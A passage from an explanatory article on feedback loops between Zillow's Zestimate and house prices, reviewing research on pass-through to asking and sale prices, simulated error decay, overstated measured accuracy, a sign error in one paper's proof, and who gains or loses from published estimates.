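| Austin | $507,480 | $543,220 | $562,340 |
| Boston | $782,180 | $826,560 | $830,550 |
| Pittsburgh | $223,280 | $248,780 | $253,270 |

By these averages, the Zestimate closed about two thirds of the gap in Austin and most of it in the other two cities. The comparison is rough because some homes had no Zestimate after listing.

Some of the movement could have come from corrected home facts, or from market news that reached Zillow and the seller at the same time. Fu and colleagues therefore compared homes whose pages they had copied one day before listing with those copied one day after. Controlling for the usual features, a 1% higher asking price was associated with a 0.539% higher Zestimate the day before listing and a 0.565% higher Zestimate the day after. The difference is statistically significant but very small. Zillow's account of the June update is stronger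 evidence that the asking price directly affects the Zestimate.

A listing also affects other homes. Before it was listed, a typical home served as a comparable for only a handful of others on Zillow, but afterwards it could serve as one for as many as 150. The home's own Zestimate moved closer to the eventual sale price as the closing date approached, and closer again after the sale.

### A simulated 20% error

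Fu and colleagues used these estimates to simulate 10,000 comparable homes. If nobody saw a Zestimate, each home would list for 102 and sell for 100. In each simulated week, an off-market home has a 0.05% chance of going up for sale, and a home listed at 102 has a 5.5% chance of selling. Homes with higher asking prices sell more slowly.

For 20 weeks every Zestimate is correct and prices stay where they are. In week 21, each Zestimate receives a random error that averages 20 points, with a standard deviation of 10. A home with an error of exactly 20 that goes on the market then passes through four steps:

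1. The owner asks for 102 + 0.733 × 20 = 116.7.
2. The Zestimate rises in response to the asking price, to 120 + 0.565 × 14.7 = 128.3.
3. The home sells for 100 + 0.081 × 28.3 = 102.3.
4. The new Zestimate for all off-market homes is the average of the previous week's asking prices, scaled down by 100/102, and its sale prices.

Average asking and sale prices jumped and then fell quickly, returning to their starting levels after about 60 weeks. In a second simulation, Fu and colleagues raised one week's sale prices by 20% instead, and prices returned to their starting levels within 20 weeks.

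Errors fade in these simulations mainly because the owner passes on only part of the error to the asking price and buyers pass on only a small part to the sale price. Averaging also helps, because if one home's Zestimate is too high and another's is too low, the errors tend to cancel when both homes serve as comparables. Random errors that averaged zero had no significant effect on average prices. But averaging can't remove an error that all the homes share, which is why the simulated shock had to average 20% to have much effect.

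In step 2 the Zestimate moves away from the asking price, rising from 120 to 128.3 although the owner is asking only 116.7, whereas in the real data it moves towards the asking price. This happens because the formula adds 0.565 times the increase in the asking price to a Zestimate that already contains the error. The 0.565 is also far too high as a measure of the asking price's effect, since the link was already 0.539 the day before listing. Both choices exaggerate the error, but they hardly change the sale price because buyers respond so little.

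### The route through the asking price

Step 3 has a larger problem, which works in the opposite direction. In the simulation's formula, the sale price depends only on the Zestimate, so asking for 14.7 points more does not raise the sale price. But 0.081 is the effect of the Zestimate at a given asking price. In the same regression, a 1% higher asking price went with a 0.939% higher sale price. If both 0.733 and 0.939 were causal, 69% of the Zestimate's error (0.733 × 0.939) would reach the sale price through the asking price, about six times as much as in the simulation. The estimates from close to the updates give 57%.

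The 0.939 is almost certainly too high for this purpose, because Fu and colleagues had an instrument for the Zestimate but not for the asking price. Most homes with high asking prices have something to justify them, such as a new kitchen, which buyers can see and will pay for. A home whose owner asks for more only because the Zestimate was wrong has nothing extra to offer, so it may attract lower offers or go unsold until the owner cuts the price. An effect of zero isn't plausible either, since buyers and sellers usually negotiate from the asking price.

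The following table adds this route to the simulation's other formulas. For simplicity, it sets each new estimate to the average sale price under the previous estimate. The last column allows 73 days for each retraining because homes in Boston and Pittsburgh took about that long on average to go from listing to closing.

| Effect of a 1% higher asking price on the sale price | Share of the Zestimate's error that reaches the sale price | Error in the sale price after a 20% error in the Zestimate | Retrainings until the error is below 1% | Approximate time |
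| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% (as in the simulation) | 0.115 | 2.3% | 2 | 5 months |
| 0.47% (half the regression figure) | 0.459 | 9.2% | 4 | 10 months |
| 0.939% (the regression figure) | 0.803 | 16.1% | 14 | 2 years 10 months |

The times are only a rough guide, because Zillow learns from a continuous stream of sales and sees asking prices much sooner. If each new estimate gave equal weight to asking and sale prices, which is closer to step 4, a round of retraining would leave 76% of the error with the missing route and 42% without it. With the route, reducing the error from 20% to below 1% would take 11 rounds rather than four.

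Errors fade in every row of the table, so Fu and colleagues are right that the loop doesn't preserve a one-off error forever. Their conclusion that errors are short-lived is weaker, because it depends heavily on leaving out the asking price. Recurring errors also build up more when the pass-through is high. By the formula b/(1 − a), a new error of 1% in every round would build up to 1.1% at a pass-through of 0.115 and to about 5% at 0.803.

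Regressing the sale price on the Zestimate before listing, with the algorithm updates as instruments and without holding the asking price fixed, would give a more direct answer by measuring both routes together. Fu and colleagues have the data for this regression but don't report one. Malik and Manzoor (2023), in *Does Machine Learning Amplify Pricing Errors in the Housing Market*, used another method and roughly estimated sale prices' overall reliance on the Zestimate at between 0.1 and 0.5, which would make the top two rows more realistic than the bottom one.

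### The test with COVID-19

Fu and colleagues also looked for lasting errors in real prices, using the US declaration of a national emergency in March 2020. They studied homes whose owners had listed them in the four weeks before the declaration and found buyers after it. The owners had set their asking prices without knowing what was coming, so an unusual gap between sale and asking prices would mostly reflect a sudden change in demand.

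For each zip code, the economists measured how far these homes sold above or below their asking prices, after allowing for the features of the homes and the area, and subtracted the same measure for 2019. They called a zip code positive if the result was above one percentage point and negative if it was below minus one, and dropped the rest. If feedback preserves such disturbances, homes listed later in the positive zip codes should have stayed more expensive than similar homes in the negative ones.

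| Listed in 2020 | Gap in Zestimates before listing | Gap in asking prices | Gap in sale prices |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March–April | 5.6% (3.2) | 1.6% (3.2) | −1.5% (2.9) |
| May–June | 4.8% (2.3) | 4.3% (1.8) | 4.7% (1.7) |
| July–August | 4.5% (2.4) | 4.9% (2.2) | 2.7% (2.4) |
| September–October | 2.1% (2.5) | 2.7% (2.5) | 1.7% (2.3) |
| November–December | 4.0% (3.2) | 2.3% (2.9) | −2.7% (2.8) |

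The figures in brackets are standard errors, in percentage points. The two groups differed little before the pandemic. Gaps opened in the spring and summer of 2020, but none was statistically significant from September on, so Fu and colleagues concluded that the disturbances had faded. They add that real, lasting differences between the areas would have kept the gaps open.

However, a gap that is no longer statistically significant may still exist. The gap in Zestimates was 4.0% at the end of the year, not much smaller than in the summer, and it lost significance partly because the estimate of the gap had become less precise. The gap in asking prices fell from 4.3% in May and June to 2.3% six months later. With 73 days per round, a pass-through of 0.8 would have reduced it to about 2.5%, while a pass-through of 0.115 would have nearly eliminated it. The standard error is 2.9 points, so the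 data are consistent with both. Sale prices suggest the faster recovery, but they are nearly as noisy. The test is decent evidence that gaps do not keep growing, but it provides little evidence on whether they take five months or two years to close.

Silaghi and colleagues, whose own model predicts that errors in either direction push prices up, raise two objections to the study. One is that the pandemic came from outside the loop between people and the algorithm, so we can't learn from it what happens when the algorithm itself keeps making errors. This seems right, and it also applies to the simulation, which adds a single error to an otherwise perfect algorithm.

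They also object that Fu and colleagues assume that positive and negative errors cancel out. This objection matters less for the main simulation, where the average error was 20% upwards and still faded. But the errors may not cancel completely. In the earlier version of the study, both sellers and buyers relied more on the Zestimate when it was close to or above the value suggested by local comparables than when it was below, so overestimates may raise prices more than underestimates lower them.

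### Hiding estimates that disagree with the seller

Inman's *What's the deal with Zillow changing its Zestimates* (2018) described three ways Zillow sometimes responded when a Zestimate and an asking price were far apart, which the company confirmed. Zillow could change the estimate, remove it from the top of the page but leave it further down, or keep it at the top with a warning that "we might be missing something". A spokeswoman said the choice depended on a "sliding scale" but didn't explain how it worked. She also said Zillow changed the estimate when it thought the listing agent had information the company lacked.

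Fu and colleagues found signs of this practice in their data. Zestimates that were well above or below the asking price were more likely to disappear after the home was listed. When they added a rule to their simulation that hid any Zestimate more than 20 points from the asking price, the original error had much less effect on sale prices, and asking prices recovered faster.

The benefit is probably smaller in reality, because hiding an estimate after listing comes too late to influence the asking price. It also tends to target the wrong cases, because an owner who closely follows a mistaken Zestimate sets an asking price near it, and Zillow sees no conflict. The largest conflicts arise when the owner has already ignored the Zestimate.

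In the earlier version of the study, buyers and sellers responded less to a home's Zestimate when the Zestimates of comparable homes in the same community had been far from those homes' actual prices. This seems likely to weaken the feedback where Zestimates are inaccurate, provided that people can see the actual prices, which they often can't in Austin.

### What has changed since 2019

Fu and colleagues' main estimates of how people respond to the Zestimate come from listings from 2019, and those in the earlier version of the paper come from listings from 2019 to 2021. In June 2021, three months after the researchers took their last snapshot, Zillow introduced its neural network for off-market homes, which it says reacts more quickly to market trends than the old system did. Faster reactions shorten each round of the feedback loop, so a one-off error should fade sooner, but an unusual run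 of sales should also affect the estimates for neighbouring homes sooner.

Zillow has also changed how it treats listed homes. A home for sale for about a year or longer may now go back to an off-market valuation, which doesn't use the asking price. Owners and agents can ask Zillow to hide a listed home's Zestimate where the local listing service's rules allow it. Zillow attributes other missing Zestimates to a lack of reliable data or too much uncertainty, and no longer mentions disagreement with the asking price. Such disagreements should be rarer now that the asking price is an input.

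None of this does much for an owner who is deciding what to ask, because she still sees the much less accurate off-market estimate.

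## How a displayed estimate can make a model look more accurate than it is

Zillow publishes an error rate for off-market Zestimates, which owners can use to judge how far to trust them. It calculates the rate from sale prices because nobody can observe a home's true value, so the rate is too low if the estimates pulled those prices toward them. If a home worth $400,000 has an estimate of $440,000 and the pass-through is 0.5, it sells for $420,000. The recorded error is then $20,000, although the estimate was $40,000 too high.

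Testing on new sales, the standard safeguard in machine learning, doesn't solve this. Zillow tests its estimates against sales made after the period its training data cover, but the buyers and sellers could see estimates too. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a survey, defines a feedback loop as a case where a model's earlier predictions affect its validation data as well as its training data. *A Mathematical Model of the Hidden Feedback Loop Effect in Machine Learning* (2024) illustrates the problem with a house-price model that learns from purchases it recommended. Tax offices can also make their values look more accurate than they are by adjusting them to match sales they already know about.

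In *Does Machine Learning Amplify Pricing Errors in the Housing Market*, Nikhil Malik of the University of Southern California and Emaad Manzoor of Cornell University also assumed that people decide how much to trust an estimate from its measured error. Under this assumption, a low measured error increases trust, which brings sale prices closer to the estimates. The measured error then falls again, although the estimates are no better than before.

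### From measured error to trust

In the model, a home's true value is the average price it would fetch if its owner could sell it thousands of times with no estimate on display. People form their own view of that value from agents, neighbours and local sales. The errors in these views have variance h, where variance is the average squared error and its square root is the typical error. The platform's measured error has variance m. People give the estimate a weight of α and their own view a weight of 1 − α, where

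α = h/(h + m).

This is the usual formula for combining two independent measurements with the least error. If the two seem equally accurate, each gets half the weight. The weight α is also the pass-through, since it determines how far the sale price moves with the estimate.

Displaying the estimate lowers m in two ways. The average sale price moves towards the estimate, which now misses it by only 1 − α times its true error. The random variation in sale prices also shrinks by a factor of 1 − α, because it comes from differences between people's own views, and those views now count for less. If the measured variance was r × h before anyone saw the estimates, it becomes

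m = (1 − α)² × r × h.

Substituting this into the formula for α and rearranging gives

(1 − α) × (1 − rα(1 − α)) = 0.

So trust stops changing if α = 1 or if α(1 − α) = 1/r. Since α(1 − α) is never more than ¼, the second solution exists only if r is at least 4, meaning the estimate's typical error is at least twice people's own. If r is below 4, people end up relying on the estimate completely, even if it is considerably less accurate than they are.

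The table assumes people's own typical error is $10,000. In each round, the platform publishes its latest measured error and people adjust their trust. The formulas leave out a small term for the limited number of sales behind each estimate.

| r | Measured error before display | Trust in the first three rounds | Final trust | Final measured error | True error of the estimate | Final error in sale prices |
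| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | $14,100 | 0.33, 0.53, 0.69 | 1 | $0 | $13,500 | $13,500 |
| 4 | $20,000 | 0.20, 0.28, 0.33 | 0.5 | $10,000 | $19,600 | $10,000 |
| 6 | $24,500 | 0.14, 0.18, 0.20 | 0.21 | $19,300 | $24,200 | $6,000 |

Before display, the measured error is slightly higher than the true error because sale prices vary for reasons unrelated to the estimate, so a platform that kept its estimates secret would slightly understate its accuracy. By the end, a platform that displays its estimates overstates its accuracy in every row. With r = 2, it can report no error at all while its estimates are still off by $13,500.

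With r = 6, trust settles at 0.21 and returns there after a small disturbance. A second balance point, at 0.79, is unstable, and if trust started above it, trust would climb to 1. In general, a small change in trust near a balance point leads to a change 2α times as large in the next round, so trust can settle only below 0.5 or at 1. At the boundary, r = 4, trust rises slowly to 0.5, and a slight increase beyond that would send it to 1.

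The last column shows that improving the estimate from r = 6 to r = 2 nearly halves its true error but more than doubles the error in sale prices, because people now rely on it entirely. With no estimate at all, sale prices would be off by only about $4,100. Bargaining can remove disagreements between people, but not a mistake they all share. Malik and Manzoor explain this with a $100 painting that people value at anywhere from $80 to $120. After learning from one another, they trade it for between $96 and $104. If everyone sees an estimate of $110 and gives it half the weight, the price ends up between $103 and $107.

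If everyone is willing to pay $105 for the painting, it is arguably worth $105. For a seller who only wants to predict her sale price, the measured error is the right figure. It is misleading if she uses it to judge how much the estimate adds to what she and her agent already know about her home.

### Do people take the stated error at face value?

Zillow encourages people to judge a Zestimate's accuracy by its value range. *Home in the Range*, an older Zillow post, describes a narrow range as a sign of a "good track record of accuracy in that area (vs. sales prices)". The company's current explainer gives the example of a $260,503 Zestimate with a range from $226,638 to $307,394, and tells readers to consider the size of the range because it indicates the estimate's "anticipated accuracy". If the displayed estimate influences sale prices, a range based on those prices can make the model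 look more accurate than it is, just as an error rate based on them can.

It is less clear whether readers follow this advice. Malik and Manzoor report in their introduction that reliance on the Zestimate varies with the width of its range, but they give no table or estimate to support this. Differences between cities fit the idea. In the earlier version of the study of Austin, Boston and Pittsburgh, sellers relied on the Zestimate most in Austin and least in Pittsburgh. The median errors for off-market homes that Zillow published in July 2025 were lowest in Austin (6.20%), higher in Boston (6.74%) and highest in Pittsburgh (11.37%). But this comparison covers only three cities, the error rates are from several years later, and Austin's sellers have another reason to rely on the Zestimate because sale prices there are undisclosed.

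If people used the estimate's true error instead of the measured one, the loop would no longer reinforce itself. With r = 2, the weight they give the estimate would settle at 0.35. The platform's measured error would still be too low, at about $9,200 against a true error of $13,500. Malik and Manzoor point out that each seller would prefer other homes' estimates to be hidden, because those homes' sale prices would then be better evidence, but no seller gains from hiding her own.

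The result also depends on how many people use the estimate. Malik and Manzoor multiply α by a number λ between 0 and 1, which stands for general trust in the estimate and how widely people have adopted it. When r = 2, halving λ from 1 to 0.5 cuts final trust from 1 to 0.23, because lower initial reliance weakens the feedback that builds trust.

Complete trust also depends on the assumption that all random variation in sale prices disappears once people agree with the estimate. Real sale prices also depend on who happens to be looking that week and how urgently the seller needs to move. If these factors always left a spread of $4,100 in sale prices, trust in the r = 2 case would level off at about 0.81 and the measured error at $4,800. The measured error would still be far below the true error of $13,500, so overconfidence would remain even though trust would no longer become complete.

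### A sign error in the proof

Malik and Manzoor also argue that displaying estimates makes them less accurate, even though it makes them look more accurate. This is Proposition 1 in their paper, and the printed argument for it contains a mistake.

The software in the model groups similar homes and values each at its group's average recent sale price. With N sales and Q groups, each average is based on N/Q sales. Random variation in those prices adds (1 − α)² × δ × h × Q/N to the variance of the estimate's true error. Here δ is the share of the variance in people's own views that remains after bargaining, which the paper calculates as 1/6 under its simplest assumptions.

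Since (1 − α)² equals 1 − α(2 − α), displaying the estimate should reduce the variance by α(2 − α) × δ × h × Q/N. Equation 14 in the paper implies this reduction, but equation 15 adds the term instead of subtracting it. The only proof of Proposition 1 depends on that plus sign. With the correct sign, displaying the estimates would make them slightly more accurate, because averages of less variable prices are more reliable.

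However, Malik and Manzoor had also dropped a factor of 1/(1 − α²Q/N) from equation 14 to simplify it. This factor represents old errors that return to the estimate through the sale prices they influenced, so it raises the true error. With the factor restored, the sign corrected and δ = 1/6, displaying the estimate increases the true error if α is greater than about 1/(3r). Every final trust level in the table is well above this threshold, so the proposition holds in those cases. But the increase is tiny, with the typical error rising by about half a percent when r = 2, trust is complete and each group has 100 sales.

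The increase could be much larger if the errors are not independent. The paper's calculation treats the errors for the homes in a group as unrelated, so averaging nearly cancels them. But all these homes get the same estimate, and when prices in the group change unexpectedly, that estimate is wrong in the same direction for all of them. If such changes happen at random in every round, feedback multiplies the typical shared error by 1/√(1 − α²). The error is 1% larger at α = 0.15, 15% larger at 0.5 and more than twice as large at 0.9. At α = 1 it grows without limit, because every home sells for the last round's average while the true values keep moving. The paper's most dramatic conclusion, that sale prices can lose all connection with true values, therefore holds when trust in the estimate is complete (α = 1), but not when it is much lower.

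The sign error hardly affects the threshold at r = 4, because the affected term is divided by the number of sales in a group. It doesn't affect the main result at all, since the measured error falls because sale prices move towards the estimates.

No later version seems to have corrected the proof. Malik's web page, *AI in Housing Market*, lists only conference talks for the paper, the last in April 2023. In May 2026 the economics catalogue EconPapers still listed *Does Machine Learning Amplify Pricing Errors in the Housing Market* only as a working paper.

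### Testing the two halves of the loop

Malik and Manzoor collected about 25 snapshots of Zillow's pages for more than 750,000 homes in Austin, Boston and Pittsburgh between February 2019 and March 2020. Fu and colleagues studied the same cities over an overlapping period but used the data differently.

Zillow recalculates past Zestimates after some updates, so a home can have two Zestimates for the day its owner listed it: the one people saw at the time and the revised one. Malik and Manzoor treated the difference as an error in the original. They compared homes whose original Zestimate was more than 1% above the revised one with homes whose original was more than 1% below it, after matching the two groups on the revised Zestimate and recorded features.

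The two groups' average errors were +7.1% and −7.1%, a gap of 14.2 percentage points, and their sale prices differed by 2.22%. Dividing the price difference by the gap in errors gives the pass-through of about 15%. The sample had 2,414 sales, and the 95% confidence interval calculated from the standard error is about 7% to 24%. The pass-through was about 50% for small homes worth around $50,000 and 10% for large ones worth around $500,000.

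The method treats the revised Zestimate as the better guide to a home's value. If the old algorithm had captured real information about value that the new one missed, homes with high original Zestimates would have sold for more anyway, and the estimated pass-through would be too high. A worse problem would arise if the revised Zestimate reflected the later sale, but Zillow says it never uses later information in a historical Zestimate.

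The two studies found similar effects on buyers but very different effects on sellers. After controlling for the asking price, Malik and Manzoor found a 1.2% gap in sale prices, a pass-through of 0.085, close to the 0.081 that Fu and colleagues found. But Malik and Manzoor found a gap of only 1.4% in asking prices, a pass-through of 0.10, while Fu and colleagues found 0.58 to 0.73. The June 2019 update may explain part of this difference, because it added asking prices to the Zestimate's inputs. If a revised Zestimate already reflects the asking price, matching homes by Zestimate removes much of the variation in asking prices. In that case, 15% is probably too low for the overall effect on sale prices.

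Sale prices also feed back into estimates. For each home, Zillow's page showed four or five recent sales of similar homes. Malik and Manzoor studied 1,346 homes in three Pittsburgh-area zip codes and found that these sales were nearly always from the past 12 months, within two kilometres, and of homes between half and double the size. They then compared homes whose set of sales had changed with similar homes whose set had not. When the average price in the set rose by 1%, the Zestimate rose by 0.66% to 0.83%.

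According to the paper's introduction, if one home sells for $10,000 more, the Zestimates of about 25 similar homes rise by $2,000 or more. The paper gives no table for the 25 homes, and $2,000 is near the top of the range that its other results imply. An extra $10,000 on one of four or five sales raises their average by $2,000 to $2,500 and the Zestimate by about $1,300 to $2,100. These figures apply to the algorithm that Zillow used for off-market homes until June 2021, and the neural network may respond differently.

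### The wider range after June 2021

The model's new step, from a low stated error to greater trust, has the least evidence. Malik and Manzoor offer one suggestive observation about the stated error itself. The average width of the range around the Zestimate rose from 22.69% of the home's value in the three months before the June 2021 update to 24.66% in the three months after. Over the same period, the average error against sale prices fell from 4.36% to 3.41%, and the 95th-percentile error fell from 23.41% to 16.37%. More accurate estimates should normally have narrower ranges. Malik and Manzoor suggest that the old ranges had been too narrow and that Zillow fixed them, though they say this shows only that overconfidence is plausible.

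A simpler explanation is that the range may have widened because it was calculated in a new way, whether or not feedback had made the old range too narrow. Zillow said the neural network learns the two ends of its range directly from sales data, by a method called quantile regression. The network also values only off-market homes, whose median error was close to 7% in this period. An average error of 4.36% is too low for those homes alone, so the comparison probably includes many on-market estimates from a different model.

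If Zillow promised that 90% of homes would sell within their ranges and 90% did, the ranges would be well calibrated as forecasts of sale prices. But they could still be much too narrow as ranges for what the homes would have sold for if Zillow hadn't displayed the estimates.

### Has trust reached the tipping point?

The model's prediction can be roughly checked. At a pass-through of 0.15, an off-market median error of 7.2% would have been about 8.5% if nobody had seen the estimates (7.2 divided by 0.85). At 0.5, it would have been 14.4%. In studies from before online estimates, cited by Malik and Manzoor, owners' own errors were 5.3%, 14% and 16%. These figures are only loosely comparable with Zillow's median, but if the original error was 8.5%, r is well below 4 for all three. The model therefore predicts that trust should have risen to 1 and the measured error should have fallen to zero.

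Neither has happened after two decades of published Zestimates. The off-market error has barely changed since 2016, and all the estimates of pass-through to sale prices are well below 1. So the strict version of the model, in which everyone sees the displayed estimate and believes its stated error, doesn't describe the American housing market.

A pass-through of 0.15 would be stable in the strict model if r were about 7.8, which requires people's own typical error to be only about 3%. That might be true of sellers with a good agent and plenty of recent sales nearby. More likely, many people ignore the Zestimate or trust it less than its stated error would justify, which corresponds to a low λ. The available data don't show which explanation is right, but if general distrust keeps the pass-through low, anything that makes automated estimates seem more credible could raise it a good deal.

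### Correcting the stated error

A platform that knew the pass-through could correct its measured error by dividing it by 1 − α, as in the conversion from 7.2% to 8.5%. Malik and Manzoor suggest finding the pass-through by hiding the estimates for some randomly chosen homes and comparing how they sell. But buyers might draw conclusions from a missing estimate, which would distort the result. The platform could instead add small random errors to some estimates and measure how much sale prices move with them. Websites routinely run experiments like this, but few owners would accept a deliberate mistake in the published value of their home. Algorithm updates provide a similar experiment without deliberate errors, but only when they happen.

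Another option is to measure accuracy, or train the model, only on homes whose estimates nobody could see. This doesn't require knowing the pass-through, but some influence would remain, because buyers can look up the estimates of neighbouring homes. The platform would also have to permanently withhold estimates for a share of homes. It couldn't use the homes that lack a Zestimate now, because many are hard to value and would make the error look too large.

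Platforms have little financial reason to do any of this. According to Malik and Manzoor, they earn most of their income from advertising by local agents and other property businesses, and a small stated error attracts visitors by making the site seem more informative. They add that a platform that also buys homes can tolerate random errors, because gains and losses average out over hundreds of purchases. This no longer applies to Zillow, which stopped buying homes in 2021. Wider ranges would also make Zillow withhold more estimates, because it doesn't show an estimate when the range exceeds a limit. Concern for its reputation or fear of regulation could outweigh these motives. Malik and Manzoor didn't include the platform's decisions in their model, so this part of their paper is informed speculation.

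### Why individual errors can still fade

Fu and colleagues' finding that price errors fade is consistent with this. Errors in individual prices also fade in the Malik and Manzoor model, because sellers use other information too. At a pass-through of 0.15, only about $1,000 to $1,250 of a $10,000 error shared by a group of estimates carries over into the next estimates. The estimates are as likely to be too high as too low, so the model produces no general rise in house prices.

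The gap between the measured error and the true error persists because new errors keep replacing old ones as tastes change and owners remodel. Each new error moves the sale price that the platform will use to score it. At a pass-through of 0.15, the measured error is about 15% smaller than the true error, however quickly each error disappears.

Fu and colleagues hold people's reliance on the Zestimate fixed in their simulation, while Malik and Manzoor let it grow as the measured error falls, so the two studies' results would diverge if trust increased. Errors fade more slowly as reliance grows. Malik and Manzoor think this could happen in a small part of a market, such as mid-sized homes in one Austin neighbourhood after a dozen unusually expensive sales. If trust rose faster than the errors shrank, those homes could stay overpriced until sellers found no buyers and stopped believing the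 estimates. Malik and Manzoor's simulations produce cycles of growing overconfidence and sudden correction, which are mild when 40% of people use the estimates and severe when 90% do.

According to Malik and Manzoor, a 5% overpricing that lasts one to three years should be detectable from supply and demand in similar neighbourhoods, but experts could still overlook it for years. They point out that professionals who managed bundles of home loans didn't recognise the housing bubble of 2004–06. Their model can't predict how long a cycle takes. Both existing studies rely mainly on data from 2019, so they can't show whether trust is rising, but measuring the pass-through again every few years would.

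## Who gains and who loses from a published estimate

A published estimate can distort prices and still leave buyers and sellers better off, because they make mistakes without it too. Malik and Manzoor point out that a seller can't fully rely on her agent. The agent may suggest a low price to save the effort of finding a better buyer, or a high one to win her business from other agents. A free second opinion might help her even if it is often wrong by 7%.

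*Unequal Impact of Zestimate on the Housing Market* (Fu, Huang, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much better or worse off the Zestimate leaves home buyers and sellers. It covers 4,027 homes listed in 140 Pittsburgh neighbourhoods between February and October 2019. Runshan Fu also worked on the study of Austin, Boston and Pittsburgh, which measured how far the Zestimate moves prices.

### Pittsburgh with and without the Zestimate

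Zillow published Zestimates throughout Pittsburgh in 2019, so nobody could observe the same market without them. The researchers instead built a structural model, a set of equations for how sellers and buyers decide what to do. They didn't know some of the quantities in the model, such as how unsure sellers are about a home's value or how much they lose by waiting, so they chose the values that brought the model's asking prices, sale prices and selling times closest to the real ones. They then removed the estimate from what people know, without changing anything else in the model, and calculated what buyers and sellers would have done.

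Seller profit was 4.36% higher on average with the Zestimate, and buyer surplus was 5.94% higher, according to *New Research Finds Zillow's Zestimate Reduces Uncertainty and Improves Outcomes* (2025), an announcement from INFORMS, the association that publishes the study. Buyer surplus is the most a buyer would have paid for a home minus what she did pay. These are percentages of profit and surplus, which are much smaller than the price of a home.

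Both sides gain, even though a higher price helps the seller at the buyer's expense. According to the researchers, this is because sellers who are less uncertain set a higher reservation price, the lowest offer they will accept, and wait for a buyer who values the home more.

A hypothetical seller gets one offer a month, and each month of waiting costs her $4,000. Ordinary buyers would pay up to $104,000 for her home but offer $100,000. If the home has some special appeal, one buyer in three would pay up to $130,000 but offers $120,000.

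If she knows these keen buyers exist, she should turn down $100,000. Waiting for one takes three months on average and costs $12,000, but brings in an extra $20,000, so she gains $8,000. The keen buyer gets a surplus of $10,000, compared with $4,000 for an ordinary buyer. But if she thinks there is only a 50% chance that keen buyers exist, another month gives her a one-in-six chance of an extra $20,000. That is worth about $3,300, less than the month costs, so she sells for $100,000. An estimate that raises her confidence above 60% changes her decision, and both she and the eventual buyer gain.

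The ordinary buyer, however, has to find another home. In *Machine Learning Algorithm That Prices Properties' Value Benefitted Market*, a summary for Carnegie Mellon University, Miller notes that buyers in the researchers' model look at one property at a time and never get into bidding wars. Real buyers shop around, and Malik and Manzoor cite a survey in which the average American buyer toured 15 homes and made offers on 10. When buyers can easily turn to another home, a seller has less to gain from holding out, and when every seller holds out, buyers spend longer searching. Both effects would probably make the true gains smaller than the model's, though bidding wars might increase sellers' gains.

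### Why poorer neighbourhoods gain more

The Zestimate is less accurate in Pittsburgh's poorer neighbourhoods, yet they gained the most from it in percentage terms. Rotman Insights Hub's *How AI is making housing markets fairer* reports results for three groups of neighbourhoods, which the researchers defined by Zestimate.

| Neighbourhoods | Zestimate | Rise in seller profit | Rise in buyer surplus |
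| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Poor | Below $130,000 | 4.78% | 9.09% |
| Mid-range | $131,000 to $279,000 | 4.19% | 3.26% |
| Rich | Above $280,000 | 4.21% | 7.26% |

The more an estimate adds to what a seller already knows, the more it helps her. Suppose owners in a poor area misjudge their homes' values by a typical 20%, and the estimate misses by 15%. If the two errors are unrelated, the best weighted average of the two figures has a typical error of 12%, eight percentage points better than the owners' guesses. In a rich area where owners miss by 10% and the estimate by 7.5%, the combined error is 6%. The estimate is twice as accurate there, but it improves on the owners' guesses by only four points. Nitin Mehta, one of the researchers, told Rotman Insights Hub that sellers in poor neighbourhoods often lack access to good agents and have less market information.

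Prior uncertainty doesn't obviously explain every result in the table. Buyers in rich neighbourhoods gained more than twice as much as those in mid-range ones, perhaps because expensive homes differ more from one another and are harder to value. Miller gives slightly lower figures for most groups, possibly from an earlier version of the study, but they follow the same pattern.

The researchers also concluded that the Zestimate reduces inequality, which is true in percentage terms but probably not in dollars. If profit is a similar share of the price everywhere, the seller of a $400,000 home in a rich area gains about 3.5 times as much money as the seller of a $100,000 home in a poor one.

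Param Vir Singh, another of the researchers, said that making the Zestimate as accurate in poor neighbourhoods as in rich ones could increase "total economic surplus" by another 31%. But having a Zestimate at all adds only about 5% to 9% to the surplus in those neighbourhoods, so he more likely meant that its benefit would grow by 31%. Either way, poor areas' larger percentage gain from the Zestimate does not justify leaving their estimates less accurate.

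### When the estimate for a home is wrong

Many people lost despite the average gains. INFORMS reports that among homes with Zestimates that were too high, 73% still gave the buyer a higher surplus than they would have without the Zestimate. Among homes with Zestimates that were too low, only 44% gave the seller a higher profit, so most of these sellers gained nothing or lost. A family selling its only home can't average out such errors over many sales, as a company can.

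Overestimates can hurt sellers too. In *Online Property Valuation, Price Discovery, and Market Efficiency in the Housing Market*, a doctoral dissertation at Georgia State University, Chung (2022) found that sellers whose Zestimates were too high also asked too much. This led to price cuts of 2%, or $8,600 on a $430,000 home, and delayed sales by three days on average. These sellers were also more likely to take their homes off the market. Those who did sell got more than sellers of similar homes whose Zestimates were too low.

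Some homes in Chung's overvalued group may have sold for more because they were better than their recorded features suggested. That wouldn't explain why owners had to cut the asking price or withdraw the home from sale, so some owners do seem to have asked too much. The sale prices also exclude the owners who withdrew, whom the overestimate may have harmed most.

The seller waiting for a keen buyer could make the same mistake. Suppose a misleading estimate makes her 80% sure that keen buyers exist when there are none. Each month without one lowers her confidence, to 73%, then 64%, then 54%, when she gives up and accepts $100,000. The error has delayed her sale by three months and cost her $12,000. Bruneel-Zupanc (2021), in *Imperfect Information, Learning and Housing Market Dynamics*, found evidence of this kind of learning in Pennsylvania sales from 2011 to 2014. Sellers who faced low demand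 lowered their expectations, which helps explain why asking prices fell over time. Chung found an average delay of three days, which suggests that most sellers learn much faster than this one or are less misled to begin with.

At a pass-through of 0.15, a $10,000 overestimate moves $1,500 from the buyer to the seller, so the two together are no poorer. A delayed or abandoned sale, however, causes a loss that nobody else gains. Chung concluded that inaccurate estimates can make the market less efficient. This is consistent with the Pittsburgh study, because Chung compared homes with different errors, while the Pittsburgh researchers compared having a Zestimate with having none. NYU Stern's *Zillow's Zestimate* also describes slower sales after overestimates and lower prices after underestimates, but reports that the benefit of reduced uncertainty outweighed these harms on average.

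### Agreement and race in Philadelphia

A published estimate can also help a buyer and seller agree on a price, because both can see it. *Algorithmic Outputs as Information Source* (Yu, 2020) studied 120,482 homes sold in the Philadelphia area between May 2017 and May 2019, and found that sale prices responded to changes in the Zestimate that had nothing to do with the homes themselves. People relied on the Zestimate more when their private information made agreement harder. If a seller believes her home is worth $210,000 and a buyer believes it is worth $190,000, they can settle on a public estimate of $200,000 even if neither fully trusts it.

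Fu, Jin and Liu warn that earlier studies of the Zestimate, including Yu's, relied largely on Zillow's recalculated charts of past values, which makes the size of the effect less certain.

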